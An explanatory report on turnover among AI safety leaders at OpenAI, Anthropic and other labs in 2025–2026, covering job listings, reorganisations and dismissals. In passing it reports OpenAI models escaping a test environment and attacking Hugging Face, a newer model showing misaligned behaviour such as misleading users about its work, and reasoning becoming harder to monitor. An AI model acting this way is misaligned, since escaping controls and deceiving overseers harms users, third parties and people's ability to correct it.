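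The new head's job was to catch mismatches between threat models, evaluations and safeguards. Suppose the danger is a novice trying to make a known biological weapon, and the threat modelers conclude that failed laboratory work usually stops such a person, rather than a lack of textbook knowledge. The evaluation should then test how well the AI model can explain why an experiment went wrong, because textbook questions alone would measure the wrong skill. Safeguards that block requests for recipes but allow laboratory troubleshooting would also miss the step that matters.

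The head would also interpret the test results and make sure they "directly inform launch decisions". The same results would feed into safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The head would also keep revising the framework as new risks appeared. OpenAI wanted all this to keep pace with "rapid product cycles".

The head would lead only a "small, high-impact team" within Safety Systems but would have to coordinate work across research, engineering, product, governance and the teams that enforce OpenAI's usage policies. Many of the people doing that work therefore reported to someone else.

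OpenAI asked for deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field. Applicants needed experience designing or running rigorous tests of complex systems, and had to be comfortable making high-stakes technical judgements under uncertainty. Experience in biosecurity, cybersecurity, threat modelling or deceptive behaviour by models was "nice to have". OpenAI did not specify a degree or a number of years in the field.

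The management requirement was also fairly loose. Applicants could have either led technical teams or driven projects across several departments. Teal classed the job as executive level, but someone who had never run a safety organisation could have met every condition. OpenAI seems to have wanted a technical organiser who could work fast, and was flexible about where that person came from.

### How much the job paid

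OpenAI offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE reported $550,000, and Rogelberg gave $550,000 in the headline and $555,000 in the text. The lower figure is probably rounded. After the appointment, The Times of India's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares update on $555,000 position* described the salary as "up to" $555,000, but the listing gives a single figure.

OpenAI did not say how much equity it was offering, so the total pay is unknown. The shares could have been worth more than the salary, since investors then valued the company at roughly $500 billion.

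The head of preparedness post offered a base salary of $555,000, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* called unusually high. The pay may have been high for the industry, but it was not exceptional inside OpenAI, where an undated listing for a technical lead in safety research gives a range of $460,000 to $555,000. If the two listings date from around the same time, the salary is poor evidence that OpenAI ranked the post above its other senior safety jobs.

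### Powers the listing did not mention

In the listing, OpenAI did not give the head power to stop or delay a release. The head would make sure results "inform" decisions, which means supplying evidence to whoever makes them. This fits the framework, which leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

SiliconANGLE made the job sound more powerful, writing that the head would determine when a model needed extra safeguards or limits on its deployment. The full text supports the claim about safeguards better than the one about limits. OpenAI put the head in charge of safeguard design, but did not say the head could hold back a model whose safeguards fell short.

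OpenAI also did not promise a seat on the Safety Advisory Group, direct access to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or a share of the company's computing power for running tests. It named the department but not the executive the head would report to.

These gaps would be normal in most job advertisements, which seldom list committee memberships. OpenAI may have offered more in private, but it did not publicly promise such powers. A head without them would have had to rely on persuasion, and OpenAI did ask for someone who could "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions".

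The job was also "at-will", the usual American arrangement, so the employer could end it at any time. The head of preparedness had no stated term, unlike the members of the Safety Advisory Group.

The business site Quartz pointed to another limit, in the framework itself. OpenAI allows itself to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections. A head of preparedness could therefore spend months building safeguards to one standard and then see the company change it in response to a competitor.

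### A vacancy or a publicity campaign?

Commentators at the time offered two explanations for the search. One was that OpenAI had a gap to fill after Candela's move, just as the need for the role was growing. Earlier in December, the company had said that some upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The other, from Quartz, was that OpenAI was answering critics who thought it treated danger as a matter of opinion, by making one person directly responsible for it.

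Rogelberg's article names Aleksander Mądry as the previous head and leaves out Candela, so a reader would conclude that the role had been empty since the summer of 2024. It had been empty for only nine months when Altman posted.

The other explanation was that OpenAI needed better publicity. During 2025 several families had sued the company for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions and linking some users' suicides to their conversations with it. Rogelberg reported that a New York Times investigation in November had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Quartz cited a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% said the same of its benefits. Quartz's writer thought OpenAI was, "at minimum", trying to look like a company that could release frontier models responsibly.

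Mental health is the best test of these explanations, because Altman raised it when he announced the search but the job listing does not mention it. The effect of models on users' mental health was dominating the news about ChatGPT at the time, and after Altman's post several outlets described it as part of the job. The listing's examples of risk areas are cybersecurity and biology, and the framework has no category for the psychological effects of a chatbot. OpenAI was handling that problem by other means, including an eight-person advisory council and easier access to crisis hotlines.

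That supports the view that the post was partly meant for the public, but it does not show that the job was a sham. OpenAI had opened the search before Altman publicised it, the duties were specific, and the company filled the job within about seven weeks of listing it. If OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it could have stopped at the announcement. Most likely, the company had a real vacancy that it had left unfilled for most of a year, and Altman advertised it when doing so also helped the company's reputation.

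### Scandinaro's appointment

Altman announced Scandinaro's hiring on X on 3 February 2026, 38 days after his first post about the search. The date appears on the copy of the message in VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026). Scandinaro had been on Anthropic's technical staff since May 2025, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*.

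The Times of India reprinted statements by Altman and Scandinaro. Altman said that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and would need safeguards to match. He put Scandinaro in charge of the company's efforts against severe risks and added, "I will sleep better tonight." Scandinaro thanked his former colleagues and warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He said there was a lot of work to do "and not much time to do it".

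OpenAI had some reason to hurry. The Decoder noted that the company had recently disclosed a "high" cybersecurity rating for a new coding model. In December, OpenAI had described this risk as a possibility for future models, but it was already present by the time the company had someone to lead the work on it.

Altman also said he would work with Scandinaro "very closely" on changes "across our entire company". That went well beyond the job listing, which described a small team and emphasized collaboration. Support from the chief executive can make up for a lack of formal power, because other managers are more likely to cooperate with someone the chief executive backs, but only while the chief executive stays interested. Neither man said what the changes would be, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company made them.

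Scandinaro arrived during a dispute over resources. Current and former employees had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was moving resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported claims that researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executives' approval. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. The complaints came from people working on long-term projects and on products such as the video generator Sora. They may not have applied to preparedness, because OpenAI needed its tests before it could release anything. Still, a new head with a small team and no guaranteed computing budget would have had reason to take the complaints seriously.

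### Less than six months in the post

Scandinaro stopped leading preparedness at the end of July 2026. TNW put his time in the post at around five months, but it was nearly six counting from Altman's announcement. His tenure was the shortest of the three heads so far, compared with about nine months for Mądry and eight for Candela. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that one analyst had compared the company's turnover in safety jobs to a Harry Potter curse, presumably the one on the Defence Against the Dark Arts post, which no teacher in the novels keeps for more than a year.

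Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI. TNW reported that he now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, a role it called narrower than his old one and, on most accounts, harder. No known statement from him or Altman explains the move. The reports also do not describe what he changed while in charge, so it is hard to judge whether he had finished something, failed at something or preferred the new subject.

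### Did OpenAI disband the team?

The move became public in mid-August through a Financial Times report. The newspaper said OpenAI had disbanded the whole preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also said senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

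OpenAI replied on 18 August through a spokesperson, who told Engadget and TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two outlets corrected their articles differently. Engadget apologised for "inaccurate information", put the denial in its headline, and added that it "understands" Scandinaro's departure from the post to be "the only change to the team". It gave no source for this, but the most likely one is OpenAI. The older part of Engadget's article still refers to "staff cuts", while TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

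Later the same day, TNW added OpenAI's denial at the top of its article, left the original text unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget accepted that it had made a mistake, while TNW presented the matter as a dispute between a newspaper and a company. TNW's approach fits the evidence better, because OpenAI rejected the word "disbanded" but did not contradict the Financial Times's description of who now does the work.

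| Question | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | OpenAI | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Scandinaro still head preparedness? | No | No, on Engadget's understanding | Yes |
| What does he do now? | Works on self-improving AI | Has not disputed this | Yes, as far as is known |
| How is the work divided? | By subject, among senior staff | By subject, among research leaders | Yes |
| Where do those people work? | In existing teams | All report to Jain | Unclear; both could be true |
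| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes | No |
| How much changed? | OpenAI broke up the team | Only the head, on Engadget's understanding | No |

Both sides could be describing the same event. The preparedness staff may already have worked in three groups, on cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement, whose leaders all answered to Scandinaro. If OpenAI then moved him and had those leaders report to Jain, it could honestly say that the team still existed and had lost only its head, while someone who used to attend Scandinaro's team meetings could honestly say that there were now three groups and no team. No known source confirms this guess. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to say whether the staff still share a manager below Jain, a budget and a common plan.

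OpenAI has not named the three research leaders either. One may be Scandinaro, who now works on one of the three subjects. OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* describes research on the safety of self-improving AI as part of the Preparedness team's work. If that was still true after July, Scandinaro may have gone from leading the team to leading, or working in, one part of it.

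The listing is undated, however, and so is OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, which also describes the team in the present tense. OpenAI could have written both before the change, so they don't show that the team continued after it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the denial a little harder to interpret. CTech quoted him defending a restructuring that would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", which is too broad a description for a change that affected one person. He may have been thinking of the July reorganisation, which put all the safety teams under a research executive, but CTech presented his words as a defence of the preparedness change. He was in a position to know, since he was, according to Axios, taking a bigger part in building the company's leadership team.

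The press also connected the change to money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and described its changes as "streamlining". Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, which TNW linked to the end of Sora. Nobody has quoted Altman or any other executive calling preparedness a side quest, so the connection is based on timing. The Financial Times found that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff, and one of its sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

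*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which readers may trust, still states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the team. An AI system wrote the summary, which is dated 16 August, two days before the denial, and does not mention it. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

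### Preparedness without a head

OpenAI continued to apply the framework after Scandinaro's move. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

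OpenAI was therefore able to reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own product without a head of preparedness. But the finding came only about a month after Scandinaro's reassignment, so the testers were probably still using methods the team had developed under him. It will take longer to see whether the tests stay up to date. It is also unclear who made the decisions that summer. TNW noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow its new model's development.

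At the same time, OpenAI was revising the framework, a task it had listed in December as one of the head's duties. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August, the day of the denials, along with new monitoring that had a computing overhead of about 20%. Someone at OpenAI had to judge whether the monitoring justified that overhead, and under the December listing, the head of preparedness would have been the obvious person to argue that it did.

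Each research leader can handle their own subject, but questions that cut across subjects are harder to assign, such as whether to use scarce testing time on biology or on hacking, or what to do about a model whose skill at hacking might also help it escape the controls on self-improvement research. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, another undated listing, describes setting targets for safeguards and getting other staff to meet them as part of the team's work. According to OpenAI, Jain is now the lowest-ranking person to whom all three research leaders report, so these questions presumably go to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety work.

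As of early December 2026, no known announcement or press report names a new head of preparedness or mentions a new search. OpenAI could have filled the post quietly, since it has left changes in this post unannounced before, as it did when Candela moved. But it advertised the last vacancy on X and celebrated the person who filled it, so it would probably have announced another permanent head hired from outside.

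## Who has led OpenAI's safety systems, and what changed in July 2026?

Lilian Weng led OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation until November 2024. Johannes Heidecke then led it until July 2026. Saachi Jain has run it since, at first as interim head. No known announcement confirms Jain in the post or names anyone else. In the week Heidecke's exit became known, OpenAI also put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, already a vice-president of research.

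### Three teams in place of one post

OpenAI's Safety Systems team dates from 2023. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down that July. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item based on reporting by The Information, the company abandoned its search for a replacement and divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems would focus on deploying advanced models safely, Preparedness would run safety assessments, and Superalignment would work on AI more intelligent than people.

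Safety Systems is the only one of the three teams whose survival nobody disputes, and its responsibilities grew. By December 2025 it included the head of preparedness post, so its leader was responsible for the subjects that two of the three teams covered.

Weng left to help found Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up. Zeff dates Heidecke's promotion to 2024, after Weng's exit, so the post was empty for at most about two months. Heidecke had worked at OpenAI for three years by then. TNW lists rule-based rewards among the subjects he covered. In this kind of training, an automated grader checks a model's answers against written rules, such as how to decline a dangerous request, and rewards the model for following them.

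Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems in April 2025, according to his contributor page on a Singapore government site (Singapore Conference on AI, *Johannes Heidecke*, 2025). That page is better evidence of his job than The Decoder, which called him "Chief of Preparedness" that month, because the conference presumably got his title from Heidecke or OpenAI.

Heidecke led Safety Systems for about 20 months, more than twice as long as any head of preparedness has stayed in that job. TNW rounds his tenure up to two years. The team has changed leaders twice, in 2024 and 2026. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* compares safety leadership at the company to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers, but the people it lists, from Jan Leike to Heidecke, held different posts.

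### Andrea Vallone's team

Andrea Vallone, who ran the model policy team under Heidecke, left OpenAI in 2025. The team does safety research, including on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that Vallone had told colleagues about the move a month earlier and would leave at the end of the year. Gizmodo puts the exit a year after Miles Brundage's, which would be October 2025, probably when Vallone told colleagues.

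OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told WIRED that the company was looking for a replacement. In the meantime, the team would report directly to Heidecke.

No known announcement or press report names a replacement for Vallone. OpenAI may still have found one, since companies seldom publicise appointments at that level. Reporters took an interest in Vallone because ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users was already in the news, and they could easily have missed a successor who started quietly in the spring of 2026. If OpenAI had not found anyone by July, when the manager covering for Vallone also left, the team would have passed to his interim replacement.

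Sam Altman announced the search for a head of preparedness days before Vallone was due to leave. The job listing did not cover mental health, so Dylan Scandinaro's appointment probably did nothing to fill the gap Vallone left in model policy.

### Heidecke's exit and Mark Chen's memo

Heidecke told staff in the week of 6 July 2026 that he was leaving. Zeff first reported his departure that Friday, based on Chen's memo to staff. Chen announced Glaese's new title, vice-president of research and safety, and wrote that Jain, as interim head of safety systems, would report to Glaese.

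Some coverage confused these two appointments. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* attributes the memo to Heidecke and describes an executive in charge of both research and safety as his replacement. According to Zeff, Jain took over Heidecke's job, while Glaese got a larger job above it.

Chen gave two reasons for the change. He wrote to staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired in a statement that he wanted safety work to be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

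The two reasons support each other. Suppose a safety team first sees a model after training is finished, and finds that the model misleads users about the work it has done. Researchers can retrain the model if the launch is months away, but if it is two weeks away, the company has to delay the launch, add a filter that may not work well, or accept the problem. A safety team that had helped design the training might have caught the fault while it was still easy to fix. A manager in charge of both groups can make sure they work together from the start, without negotiating with another department.

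OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, and Zeff reported that the company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Such behaviour can develop during training, which supports Chen's case for involving safety staff early. It is also a reason to have someone who can hold a model back when early involvement has failed, but neither passage Zeff quotes from the memo addresses this.

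Chen's quoted remarks don't explain why Heidecke left. Zeff writes that the departure followed a reorganisation, but in TNW's introduction the departure comes first. If OpenAI decided on the merger first, Heidecke may have left because he did not want the job that remained. If he resigned first, his exit may have given Chen a chance to rearrange the teams. Zeff saw the memo, so his account is more reliable, but no known report quotes Heidecke on his reasons.

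Gizmodo considered two explanations. The generous one was that the industry is immature, and the stages at which a company needs safety checks keep changing as it learns how to build its products. The other was that the talk of coordination was meant to hide cuts to safety procedures, made to ship products faster. Gizmodo conceded that it had no direct evidence for the second explanation. Chen did link the change to faster releases, but he described them as a source of extra work for the safety teams. He may have been sincere about that even if the pressure for faster releases came from elsewhere in the company.

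TNW called the July merger the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. It did not identify the first. The obvious candidate is the end of Superalignment, whose remaining members moved into broader research, but that happened in May 2024, 26 months before the merger. TNW's claim that the arrangement looks familiar is better supported than its count.

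The merger may itself have created a vacancy. Glaese had been head of alignment, and it is unclear from the reports on the memo whether Glaese kept that job or someone else took it over.

### Is Jain still the interim head?

An OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to Engadget and TNW on 18 August, without the words "interim" and "systems" used in the earlier title.

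This may not mean much, because the spokesperson was defending OpenAI's handling of preparedness and had no reason to add that the person in charge of it was temporary. People also often shorten this title. Zeff's headline calls Heidecke OpenAI's "head of safety", although the article gives the full title.

The lack of an announcement since then is also weak evidence, because OpenAI is not known to have announced Heidecke's promotion in 2024 either, and he held the post for 20 months.

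It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever looked for someone else. TNW wrote in July that Jain would serve while the company searched for a permanent replacement. TNW based its article on Zeff's report, which doesn't mention a search, so TNW may have inferred one from the word "interim". There has been no known job advertisement or report of a candidate since, whereas OpenAI had publicly advertised the preparedness post.

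As of early December 2026, almost five months after the memo, Jain is the last person known to have led Safety Systems and probably still leads it. OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent before the August statement, or may never have done so. Whether Jain is interim or permanent may make little day-to-day difference to staff. It matters more when Jain has to make an unpopular recommendation, because an interim head who wants the permanent job depends on the approval of executives who may dislike the advice.

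### The ethics post and the August departures

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026, the same month as Heidecke. OpenAI did not announce her departure, which became public in August when the Financial Times published *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

Bakalar had spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist, and had held academic posts at Princeton and elsewhere. At OpenAI she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement.

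OpenAI did not dispute this in the reply that the Financial Times printed. A spokesperson said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams dealt with ethical questions as they built models. This implies that other people have absorbed the work, but OpenAI did not say who, if anyone, now handles topics such as machine consciousness. Because it named no specific person or team, OpenAI seems to have closed the post rather than handed over the work.

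Bakalar declined to comment on leaving. At a recent conference, she had made a point similar to OpenAI's reply, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have just one person as its "moral centre". Her remark is an argument for more people taking responsibility for ethics. OpenAI went from one specialist to none, and it is unclear whether anyone else took on more of the work.

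These exits came amid a much wider turnover of executives. Twelve had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, according to a Business Insider count that TNW cites. They included Brad Lightcap, who had been finance chief and operating chief. A source told Axios that people viewed the departures as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership".

The quotation is weak evidence that OpenAI was removing poor managers, some of whom happened to work on safety. The source is anonymous and did not single out Heidecke or Bakalar, and Axios does not say whose view the source was describing. The rest of the article is mostly about selling to businesses, where Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hoped a new leadership team would overtake Anthropic. Success in that market is a poor measure of an ethicist or a head of safety systems, though a revenue chief can be judged by it.

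OpenAI's public remarks don't support the claim either. Chen said the company was grateful for Heidecke's contributions, and a spokesperson thanked Bakalar for hers. Companies say this about almost everyone who leaves, so the thanks are weak evidence that the two had done well. OpenAI's next decisions are more informative. It hired Dali Rajic, an experienced executive from the security company Wiz, to replace its chief revenue officer, as one would expect if it wanted a better performer in the same job, but it did not replace its ethicist.

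### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

More junior safety staff left in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report of 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published their open letter a week after the report.

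None of them was a head of safety, but they had considerable responsibilities, which Korbak and colleagues set out in the letter.

| Researcher | Before joining the safety staff | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Alignment research at Anthropic | Monitoring models' written reasoning; co-writing the company's safety strategy; acting as technical contact for outside investigators |
| Jasmine Wang | Led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute | Co-leading the programme on safety cases |
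| Mikita Balesni | Founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI | Alignment tests; research on misalignment; monitoring models' written reasoning |

Korbak and Balesni both worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another model can read those steps and may spot a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. This method works only while the written steps reveal what the model is doing. Korbak had been investigating why monitoring had become harder in Astra-class models.

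OpenAI responded to the letter on 9 October in a post on X, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It did not describe the information or say what each of them had done with it.

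According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, which the company has repeatedly denied, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.

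Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but told its investigators more than he was allowed to. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing his messages and the policy that covered them, and the public statements quoted in these reports include neither. The researchers also complained that conduct considered normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. If they are right, OpenAI changed its rules or how it enforced them. If the policies were clear, as the company says, three experienced people in regular contact with outside experts misread or ignored them.

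No known source says who took over their work. The safety cases programme may have kept a leader, since Wang only co-led it. Monitoring research is probably harder to hand over, because OpenAI lost two specialists in it at once. All three had helped start a well-known position paper on the subject before they joined the company. OpenAI still employs other safety researchers who could continue the work, but any successor who deals with METR will want to know exactly what Korbak did wrong. David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on the safety team, also resigned at about the same time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). No known report names a replacement for him.

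On 16 November, OpenAI began to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, as the researchers had urged. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI also published rules for the assessors' discussions with employees, so staff now have written guidance on at least some of the contacts that the dismissals had made risky. The assessors can check whether OpenAI's monitoring works, but the company still needs its own researchers to fix any failures.

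## How have Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta replaced safety leaders?

Outside OpenAI, the clearest handover of a safety post was at Anthropic in October 2024, when co-founder Jared Kaplan replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and has no known successor. Google DeepMind changed its overall leader in August 2026, but there is no known sign that its safety leaders also changed. At xAI and Meta, the best-known events are departures and the break-up of a team, and it is not yet clear who does the safety work now.

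### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk and its nearest equivalent to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when it released version 3.0, so the post exists largely because the company chooses to have it. Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, included a commitment to keep the post.

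Under version 2, testers had to judge whether a model was far enough below each dangerous level of capability for Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, to be enough. If it wasn't, the model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic had to reduce the risk by other means until those were in place. The officer relied on these assessments when approving decisions to train or release models, and also received reports from staff who thought the company had broken its own rules.

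The job involves more judgement than this procedure suggests. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Although almost any competent officer would reach the same answer from a clear test result, a change of officer could change the decision when the evidence is this ambiguous.

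Kaplan's appointment coincided with version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, so McCandlish had been Responsible Scaling Officer for thirteen months at most. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools.

Anthropic had just reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the old policy mentioned. The change of officer doesn't look like a penalty for these lapses, because Anthropic thought they had posed minimal risk and McCandlish kept his more senior job.

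The company concluded that it had to track compliance better. It was also recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling, as AI Productivity noted. This suggests that the work needed more time than a co-founder with another job could give it.

Anthropic planned to have an executive who answered for the policy and a manager who worked on it full time. If the manager left, the executive would still answer for the work and could find a replacement. The only similar backup OpenAI made public in 2025 was its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear whom Anthropic hired as Head of Responsible Scaling, or whether the job still exists.

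Kaplan, too, had another job, as Anthropic's chief science officer. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an undated directory entry, credits him with co-writing the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. He also helped develop Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles.

The same entry lists Kaplan as the officer since October 2024, and no known announcement names anyone else. He is probably still in the post, though the evidence is thin for such an important job. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy, last updated in May 2026, does not mention the officer. This proves little, because the log's October 2024 entry also leaves out the handover from McCandlish.

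The log doesn't list the officer's exact duties under version 3 either, but it records changes to the surrounding work. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. In April, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to its board. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. Staff also have more ways to report a suspected breach, and can make an informal enquiry first.

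These changes should make it easier for people other than the officer to notice if a successor does the job badly. They also mean a successor would inherit a lot of work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to more than 80 pages and covers subjects from detecting hidden misalignment to monitoring models the company uses internally.

### Sharma's exit and the missing successor

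Sharma's post was narrower than some headlines implied. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* presented him as head of all the company's safety work, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* described his team as the group responsible for keeping AI models safe.

Anthropic had given the team a more limited job when it introduced the group in early 2025. The researchers would study jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing what it was trained to refuse. They would also work on automated red teaming, in which software searches for such weaknesses, and on ways to monitor models for misuse and misalignment. A broader Safeguards organisation built and ran the protections and maintained the rules for users.

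That organisation was still in place when Sharma left, but a research team lost its leader. The team had ten members at its launch, including Sharma. He had led it from the start, according to VKTR's *A World in Peril*, so he held the post for about a year.

In a letter to colleagues that he also posted on X, Sharma warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic. The Decoder connected this to the company's growing commercial interests, including accepting money from authoritarian regimes and working with the US Department of Defense. Sharma may have had these in mind, but the passages that The Decoder and VKTR quote don't mention any particular deal or decision.

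Neither Anthropic nor any known press report has named a new leader for the team. One of Sharma's nine original colleagues would have been an obvious choice. Anthropic could also have put the researchers under an existing manager in the Safeguards organisation, which already worked closely with them.

The closest comparison at OpenAI is Andrea Vallone's model policy team, another research group whose leader ranked below the head of safety systems. OpenAI did not announce a permanent successor either, but it said who would manage the team while it looked for one. Anthropic disclosed less in this case about who would take over, although it has a better reputation on safety than OpenAI.

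### Who leads alignment at Anthropic?

Jan Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, about two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI, and went on to co-lead its Alignment Science team. In September 2026, two outlets described Evan Hubinger as leading alignment science at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*; Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

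Stanciuc does not present Hubinger as Leike's successor, and there is no known announcement of a handover. Hubinger may share the job with Leike, in which case a reporter quoting only Hubinger could easily leave "co-" out of his title. He may also have taken over without publicity, perhaps because Leike moved to a broader role. The first explanation requires fewer unreported events, but the titles alone aren't enough to confirm it.

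Both articles were about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon did not run a safety team, so his exit left no safety post to fill. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

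Leike made his complaint public only after resigning from OpenAI earlier the same week, according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. Hubinger and Marks criticised the state of the field while still in their jobs.

If safety leaders at Anthropic feel free to do that, fewer may feel they have to leave, and the company will have fewer posts to refill. Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided the public rebukes that departing researchers have directed at OpenAI. But if that freedom keeps safety leaders there, low turnover would be poor evidence that they are satisfied. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best and was still not clearly on track.

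### The exchange of staff with OpenAI

Leike was one of several people who moved between the two companies after 2023.

| Person | Earlier job | Later job | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Co-lead of Alignment Science, Anthropic | May 2024 |
| John Schulman | Alignment lead, OpenAI | Technical alignment work, Anthropic; had left by February 2025 | August 2024 |
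| Andrea Vallone | Head of model policy research, OpenAI | Alignment research, Anthropic | January 2026 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Technical staff, Anthropic | Head of preparedness, OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Tomek Korbak | Alignment research, Anthropic | Safety research, OpenAI; dismissed in autumn 2026 | — |

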